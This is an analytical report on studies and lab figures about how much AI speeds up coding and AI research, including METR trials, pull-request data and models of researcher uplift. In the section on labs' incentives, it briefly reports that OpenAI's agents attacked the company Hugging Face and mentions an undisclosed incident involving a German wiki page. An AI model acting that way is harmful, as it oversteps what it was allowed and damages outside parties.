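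Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but METR found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Developers may have traded speed for ease, since some said that working with AI took less effort. They may also have spent some of the extra time doing more than the task required, since they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI. METR considers the evidence on both explanations unclear.

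The study had only sixteen participants, who worked in conditions that were hard for AI. METR warned against generalizing from the result, which it said was consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models are also long out of date. The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence about developers in late 2026, but the gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were is a reason to treat later self-reports with caution.

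### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR believes the data are an unreliable measure of how much AI helped.

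The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed told METR that they had withheld some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One withheld tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A study can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold a few tasks that AI would greatly speed up. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Using AI for everything cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the study, the measured saving is 10%.

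Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. These problems tend to exclude the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

Some developers also had trouble saying how long each task took, because they ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy. The resulting errors in the recorded times could make the estimate too high or too low.

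An outside reanalysis gives METR's account some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, and withholding those tasks would lower the average speedup. But the largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%, far too small to cut a task from 20 hours to 2. The withheld tasks may have been that different from the ones studied, or developers may have overestimated AI again.

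### Self-reported speed in 2026

METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Asked to look back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable at that time.

METR's first trial was running at that time. Its 16 developers thought they had saved 20% of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they were slower. The survey's figure for 2025 is close to that mistaken estimate. The survey respondents may still have been right about themselves, because they did different work and were estimating value instead of speed.

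In the trial, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents made the same error, a reported 3x speedup would mean an actual speedup of about 2x. The error may have changed since the trial, perhaps shrinking as the tools improved and people got used to them.

METR found other reasons to doubt the highest answers. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. METR could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

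Respondents seemed to believe what they reported. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, though METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied so much. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Anthropic's staff polls have mostly relied on employees' estimates of their own output.

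### A pilot comparing two models

If developers won't work without AI, an experiment can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot of this kind by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud. They randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. RE-Bench includes a very similar task, for which human experts also had eight hours.

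This design avoids several problems of the earlier trial. Participants can't hold back the tasks AI would help with most, because there is only one task. The script's running time gives an objective result. Because only active human time counts, it matters less that people do other things while an agent works.

Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8. This is a ratio of working times, and the running times of the final scripts may have differed by a much larger or smaller factor. For instance, if the easy improvements ran out after five hours, both groups could have ended with scripts that were nearly equally fast.

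The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast on this task if Opus 4.6 made no difference, and about 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already doubled their speed. Because Anthropic released the two models only four months apart, the result still suggests that the benefit was growing quickly.

How far that applies to other research engineering is uncertain. Speeding up a script is one of the tasks agents do best by themselves. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, made training code run 52 times as fast. Much of the improvement in the pilot may therefore have come from the model's work rather than the participants'. A newer model might save much less time on debugging a training run that fails for no obvious reason. METR also presents the study as a test of the method, and it reviews such notes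 less than its research reports.

### A company that ordered a doubling of output

The trials covered tasks that take hours or days. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use.

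Very little changed when the target was announced, but output per engineer had nearly doubled by April 2026, the tenth month. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with continued use, eventually reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level.

That last figure is lower than the overall doubling because He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 18, while those coworkers go from 10 to 12. The researchers would attribute a factor of 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5, to AI and the rest to whatever was affecting everyone. This comparison can't fully replace a randomized trial, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

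Engineers don't seem to have increased their number of pull requests by making each one smaller, which is one way to meet a target set by managers. The added pull requests were larger, and more of them were features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Developers reversed no larger a share of merged changes than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

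The steady rate of reversals is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether quality declined, because developers reverse a change only if someone notices a fault. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review had overtaken human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Code that works but is hard to maintain could also take years to cause trouble.

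The gains were largest in repositories created since 2022 and barely present in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were ten years old on average and AI slowed people down. He and colleagues also found no clear jump in AI users' output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The company's records don't show who used which model, so an effect could be hard to see. Or better models may help less when colleagues have to review all the code. In METR's pilot, where the only test was how fast the script ran, the newer model made a large difference.

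The researchers think their results are closer to an upper bound than to the industry average, because the company was unusually favourable to AI use, with enthusiastic managers and unlimited access.

### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with records of their AI use. They compared how output changed for developers who adopted AI tools and for similar developers who had not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The total increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. These figures count commits, and merged code still has to become a product that people use.

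The highest figure is a 180% increase in commits, but MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as deciding what a release should contain and whether it is ready. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that a 10% fall in the cost of AI effort relative to human effort raises the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are always used in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory. Kwa uses a similar quantity to convert a coding speedup into researcher uplift.

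Factors other than human bottlenecks could explain some of the gap between the growth in commits and the growth in releases. Agents may commit their work more often than people do, in which case the rise in commits overstates the extra programming. Releases may also take time to catch up with code, and some developers may be writing small programs for themselves that they don't intend to release. These are all reasons not to treat a 180% rise in commits as a 180% rise in productivity.

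AI increased pull requests at the company by less than it increased commits in the other study, but by more than it increased releases. A pull request is a step closer to finished software than a commit because it has to pass review. The two studies cover different developers, so the pattern of smaller increases closer to release may be partly coincidence.

### Comparing trials, surveys and field data

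The studies report their results in different units. The table converts them into factors, where 1 means no change and 2 means twice as fast or twice as much.

| Study | What the factor measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Speed with AI compared with no AI | 0.84 |
| METR trial, late 2025 | The same, for returning developers | 1.22 |
| METR trial, late 2025 | The same, for new recruits | 1.04 |
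| METR survey, early 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Self-reported value | 1.4 to 2 |
| He and colleagues, to April 2026 | Pull requests per developer | 1.5 |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2026 | Commits | 2.8 |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2026 | Releases | 1.3 |
| METR pilot, November 2026 | Speed with Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 |

A randomized trial is the best way to tell whether AI caused a change, because it randomly assigns who uses AI. But trials are expensive, and comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work gets harder as people come to depend on AI. METR trusts one of the two trials less, even though it had more than three times as many developers and tasks as the other.

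Surveys are cheap, and labs can run them on staff whose work outsiders never see. Labs can also use them to ask how valuable the work was, which timing tasks can't measure. But the answers people give are probably too high. Field data can cover thousands of people for years, long enough for habits to change, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. But these data are hard to interpret because people choose whether to use AI, and the records count pieces of output without showing how useful they are.

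For an ordinary developer in early 2026, the true speedup was probably well above the 4% that METR measured among its new recruits and below the threefold gain that people reported. These studies don't narrow that range much. Models have also improved since then, and METR's pilot suggests the improvement is large.

Even a precise estimate of the speedup would be of little use in predicting when a lab could do without its engineers, because all these studies measure people working with AI, while the Automated Coder milestone is about AI working alone. An engineer who is three times as fast may still be making every important decision. The speedup could grow for years before a lab reached the milestone, or it could stay modest and then jump once agents learned to handle the last few steps.

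### How far developers resemble research engineers

Like engineers who maintain a lab's main training code, the open-source developers in METR's first trial knew a large codebase well and had to meet high standards. Code for a new experiment is more like the company's newer repositories, where AI helped most. A researcher may write it in a day and use it for only a week, so it matters less whether anyone else can maintain it.

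Unlike most developers, lab engineers can use models before release, they have plenty of computing power, and many of them know the tools extremely well. This could make their gains larger than any in the table. But engineers who spend much of their time waiting for training runs, or working out why one went wrong, would gain less from faster coding.

Epoch AI has studied a group closer to the labs, the contributors to OpenAI's public repository for its Codex agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change, a method that Amy Deng developed at METR. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, their output would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work, or about three working days. These are AI models' estimates of the effort needed to write the code, and they don't measure its value. Codex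 is a software product, so most of this work is probably closer to ordinary programming than to training models.

Review could become a bottleneck in AI research, as it did at the software company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI repositories from 224 organizations. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, though the true share is presumably higher because AI often leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to be contributors running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

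## What AI labs report about AI-written code and agent use

Outsiders rarely observe engineers at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so most of what the public knows about AI's part in their work comes from the companies. In 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, and agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for about three times as many hours as its people worked. These figures show that the job has changed a lot, but each depends on what the company chose to count.

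### Amodei's prediction of 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams but "not uniformly".

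Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, used Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees to check his prediction that AI would write 90% of code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concludes that the prediction had not come true, even on the generous reading that he meant only code at Anthropic. It estimates that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all useful code, such as single-use scripts. Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of the prediction to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

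In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70 to 90% of the company's code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. In May, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged code to Claude. By October the figure was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's filing to go public. LeMagIT's headline refers to Claude's own code, which may be only part of the code Anthropic merges. If the May and October figures cover the same code, Anthropic's share reached 90% between 14 and 19 months after the prediction.

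The prediction was much less accurate for the industry as a whole. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but Nolan cites a study in *Science* with a similar result, in which AI had written about 29% of the Python functions from US programmers on GitHub.

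### The forecast of January 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI might be only six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This is a much stronger claim than the first one, because an engineer who explains a task, corrects the agent twice and tests the result has done part of the engineering without writing any code. The forecast period runs from July 2026 to January 2027 and has not quite ended.

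Anthropic has since come close to testing the forecast. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, using Epoch AI's levels of automation from 0 to 5. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise, as ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026) explains. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in about 90% of the work, which means doing large chunks under close human direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

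*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Claude models therefore judged how much of the work Claude did, and any tendency to overrate AI's contribution would have raised the result.

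The 26% also covers research decisions and other work outside software engineering, so the share for software alone could be much higher. The forecast that AI would do most software engineering from a high-level prompt could still come true on time, given how fast the share grew between February and August. A stronger forecast, that AI would do all software engineering, looks very unlikely to come true on time because people were still supervising everything in August.

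### How to count AI-written code

A company can measure AI's share of its code by counting accepted AI suggestions, lines merged into its shared codebase, or pull requests. Counting accepted suggestions overstates AI's share because programmers often change the code afterwards. If a programmer accepts 100 suggested lines and rewrites 40, only 60 AI-written lines remain. Counting merged lines avoids this problem but leaves out scripts that researchers run once and throw away. Counting pull requests gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new training system.

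Suppose two teams at a lab merge ten pull requests between them in a week. The team that builds the app merges 3,000 lines, of which AI wrote 2,700. The team that maintains the training system merges 1,000, of which AI wrote 300. Together, the teams also have AI write 6,000 lines of temporary scripts that they never merge. Agents produce one of the ten pull requests without human help, and people steer or edit the other nine.

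| What the lab counts | AI's part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, app team only | 2,700 of 3,000 | 90% |
| Merged lines, both teams | 3,000 of 4,000 | 75% |
| All lines, including temporary scripts | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% |
| Pull requests by agents alone | 1 of 10 | 10% |

All four figures are correct, so an executive could cite 90% to impress investors or 10% to reassure regulators.

Even a careful count of merged lines doesn't show how much more the engineers are producing. If they write as much by hand as before and all the AI's code is extra, then:

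total code ÷ earlier total = 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share)

If engineers still write as much code themselves as before, an AI share of 50% would mean twice as much code in total, and a share of 90% ten times as much. But if the AI only writes lines that the engineers would otherwise have typed, the total stays the same even at 90%.

As the amount of code grows, each line may also be worth less on average. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One reader objected that engineers at a good company are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. The reader would have been surprised by less than a fourfold productivity gain if AI wrote 90% of merged code. The disagreement is about how strictly a company filters what it merges, which the share of AI-written code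 doesn't measure.

### The shares at Anthropic and Google

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. The later figure of more than 80% is probably conservative, because Anthropic's system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Months earlier, Redwood Research had also distinguished merged code from this broader total.

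Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, including 49 pull requests in two days. He put the figure for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%", higher than the spokesperson's 70 to 90%. People who build a coding agent presumably rely on it more than most of their colleagues do.

The share of Google's new code that AI generates rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code. The figure covers the whole company, including products such as maps and email, so it is only a rough guide to how much code AI writes in AI research.

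Agents working alone produced about 12% of pull requests in September 2026, and people steered or contributed to the rest. This is consistent with the earlier 75% figure, since an engineer can direct an agent closely and type almost nothing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026) likewise finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

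| Company | Date | What it counted | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Merged code | Low single digits |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Code across the company | 70 to 90% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Merged code | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Claude's code | 90% |
| Google | October 2024 | New code | 25% |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | New code | 50% |
| Google | 2026 | New code | 75% |
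| Google | September 2026 | Pull requests by agents alone | About 12% |

### Eight times as much code per engineer

The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, as agents worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

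Together with the 80% share, this suggests that most of Claude's code adds to engineers' output instead of replacing handwritten code. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all handwritten. The same engineer would merge 800 in 2026, with more than 640 from Claude. At most 100 of Claude's lines can replace handwritten ones, so at least 540 are code that the engineer would not have produced at the old rate.

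Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. As an example of the extra code, the company cites more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists the fixes among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude didn't save the company four years of labour.

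Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many believe it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Claude now also reviews every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic tested this review on old changes, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Human review has still become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the customer-support company that He and colleagues studied.

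Staff estimate a smaller increase in their own output than the code counts show. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. This is half the increase in code, and one reason may be that the question should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes.

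Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. An error as large as the one in METR's first trial would reduce the gain from fourfold to about 2.7-fold, though developers in that trial used much older tools. Neither figure measures how much a lab's research speeds up as a result.

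### How often agents need help

Success rates on real work are more direct evidence of whether a lab could do without its engineers. Anthropic has a Claude model judge its staff's Claude Code sessions. A session counts as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer should look like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

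One of these tasks was the kind of debugging that software benchmarks mostly leave out. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days. But the crash was obvious, which made the problem easier to start on than a training run that silently produces a worse model.

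The success rate rose 50 points in six months, which is too much to dismiss, but another Claude model judges success, and engineers choose what to give the agent. If they kept the hardest problems for themselves, the rate would be higher than on a fair sample of their work. They may also have given Claude harder problems as it improved, in which case the figures understate its progress. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in the mix of tasks can move the rate in the short term.

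OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to step in. Between January and July 2026, agents' success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI measured by how long a person would need. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Under its stricter rule, Anthropic might count many of these as failures.

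A researcher may intervene because an early result makes them want something different, even if the agent made no mistake. This steering could continue at a lab with an Automated Coder, which replaces only the human coders. Pointing out a bug or an invalid comparison, however, is an engineer's job. OpenAI's figure includes both kinds of help, so the share of tasks that still needed an engineer could be well below half.

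### OpenAI's agent-workdays

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The count includes agents running in parallel and the subagents that other agents start. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human total.

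A researcher who keeps three agents busy all day therefore uses three agent-workdays, whether the agents make an important fix or reach a dead end. But agents can write code much faster than people, so an hour of a successful agent's time may produce more than an hour of a person's. The figure shows how heavily OpenAI uses agents, but it doesn't show that they add the equivalent of three researchers for each human one.

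Spending also rose quickly. In August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. These figures include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, whom OpenAI also counts as researchers. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

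OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's phases. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. It grew over the year, as did technical help and run monitoring, while high-level planning remained a very small share. Output volume may understate the agents' part in planning, because a decision can take far less text than a program.

The growth in technical help matches a change in how researchers seek help from people. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that made up the difference. This evidence is modest, but it concerns a part of research engineering that takes people a lot of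 time, and it doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity.

### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had reached this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

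The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Without those requirements, the claim is plausible. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering for whole projects with almost no help. A system could meet OpenAI's definition of an intern by doing the same, even if it couldn't tell whether the project was any good.

These automated research interns could take over much of a research engineer's work, but they would not amount to an Automated Coder. A lab that has them may still need engineers to turn vague problems into well-defined tasks and to step in when an agent goes wrong.

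### The labs' interest in the figures

The companies gain from appearing to automate their own work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic published the 80% and eightfold figures as it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company's filing makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay on why customers will find more to spend money on as models improve.

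The same companies have also published less flattering results. OpenAI voluntarily reported how often people intervene, and Google's safety report finds no significant acceleration of its AI research and development overall. These results deserve more trust than the flattering claims, though a company may also want to seem further from dangerous capabilities than it is. OpenAI released its figures along with warnings about its own agents, which had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), evidence had emerged only days earlier of another incident that OpenAI had failed to disclose, this one involving a German wiki page.

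Outsiders have had little chance to check what the labs report. METR reviewed internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In an earlier note, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes and are hard to compare with human effort. These reports also measure the inputs to research rather than its outputs.

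Selective reporting could exaggerate the gains, but it can't plausibly explain the whole rise in the share of code written by AI. Anthropic and Google measure this share differently, and both report a steep rise. Even Redwood Research's sceptical estimate was that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code by autumn 2025. The gain in useful output is much less certain, because the evidence for it is mostly staff estimates and code counts that Anthropic itself considers inflated.

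The share of AI-written code will also become less useful for estimating when AI could automate research engineering as it nears 100%, much like a saturated benchmark. A lab could reach 100% while its engineers still directed every session. The share of work that Claude leads, the share of pull requests that Google's agents produce alone and the rate of human intervention at OpenAI are all much further from their limits, and they are closer to what the Automated Coder milestone requires. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish such figures regularly using a shared method, so that outsiders can compare them over time and perhaps between labs.

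## How a coding speedup becomes a research speedup

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did before agents, but the extra code helps a lab only if it produces more research. Analysts estimate how much more using economists' models of production. They first estimate how much more productive the extra code makes researchers, then account for computing power, which coding agents don't add.

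### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. If coding takes a fraction *β* of a researcher's time and AI makes it *g* times as fast, then:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *β*) + *β* ÷ *g*)

A project might involve 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of reading, thinking and meetings. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.8. Even if the coding becomes instant, the project still takes 20 hours, so output can at most double.

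AI can raise that limit only by taking over some of the other work. If people still had to do a tenth of the job at their old speed, the limit would be a tenfold speedup. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with some tasks that need a human, and the share of those tasks shrinks as AI improves. It treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one kind of work limits the value of the rest. In such a model, a lab gains less and less from AI that only gets cheaper at tasks it can already do.

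### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

When agents make code faster to write, researchers can use more of it. Instead of spending a day working out which of five training methods is most promising, they might have an agent implement all five. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this change, because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of code and thought as before.

The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula, allows for this:

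research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

When *β* is one half, doubling the code raises output by 41%, and quadrupling it doubles output. Each additional line adds less, but output has no upper limit.

Kwa applied the formula to Anthropic's figures in July 2026. If researchers do as much other work as before and produce *M* times as much code, their uplift *U* is:

*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* at 8 and *β* at 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

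*β* is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift depends heavily on it, and would be 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Owen's 2024 interviews also suggested a share of about half, but covered only eight people.

### Why substitution hardly matters at eight times the code

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how easily code can substitute for other work. Kwa lets this vary by using a more general function with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, like the one Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort. A *σ* of 0 again means that code and other work are needed in fixed proportions. At 1, the general function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at high values code can replace most other work.

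Nobody knows *σ* for AI research, so Kwa asks, for each possible value, how much faster coding must have become if researchers who divide their time sensibly produce eight times as much code.

| *σ* | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
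| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that if researchers produce about eight times as much code, their overall speedup depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code requires each hour of coding to yield far more than eight times as much, but the extra code is worth less to them. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so part of the rise comes from longer hours. The speedup per hour is then smaller, but each extra line is worth more.

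The close agreement is partly luck, because the effects cancel to a first approximation when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, the same model would give an uplift of 3.4 for a *σ* of 0.5 and 6.0 for a *σ* of 2.

Kwa's method also requires the amount of code, not just the speed of coding. If a lab knew only that each hour of coding had become eight times as productive, the same two values of *σ* would give uplifts of 2.2 and 4.5. The amount of code is more informative because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

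An eightfold increase in code rules out perfect complements if researchers write only code they need. Even with instant coding, they could do only twice as much other work, so they would need twice as much code, not eight times as much. Kwa also finds values of *σ* below 0.5 implausible, because coding would have to be more than 23 times as fast and take up less than 17% of researchers' time.

Someone who is confident that code is a poor substitute for thinking could instead conclude that Anthropic's researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need.

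### How much of the extra code counts

AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code, such as a throwaway plotting script, more than high-stakes code, such as a change to the main training system, where a mistake does more harm. In a version of the model that allows for this, a 23-fold speedup on low-stakes code corresponds to a 2.8-fold speedup on high-stakes code, if researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two. The researcher uplift is then about 2.5, and Kwa's plausible range is 2.33 to 2.66.

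AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, which used much older models, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were about 1.83 times as long (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57) when they were allowed to use it. If Anthropic's code is also 1.83 times as long for the same work, its real output rose 4.4-fold, and the researcher uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

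Wordiness probably can't explain most of the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. AI was already writing most of the code by the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Wordiness could explain that later growth only if newer models wrote much wordier code than older ones, and Kwa's impression is that they don't.

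Code written by agents can contribute little to research. People at METR have used agents to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. In an analysis of transcripts from coding agents, METR (2026) warned that people who do tasks ten times faster with AI probably don't create ten times as much value, partly because they would have skipped some of those tasks without it. Measures of speed can also understate AI's value, since METR notes that they may miss its benefit on higher-value tasks.

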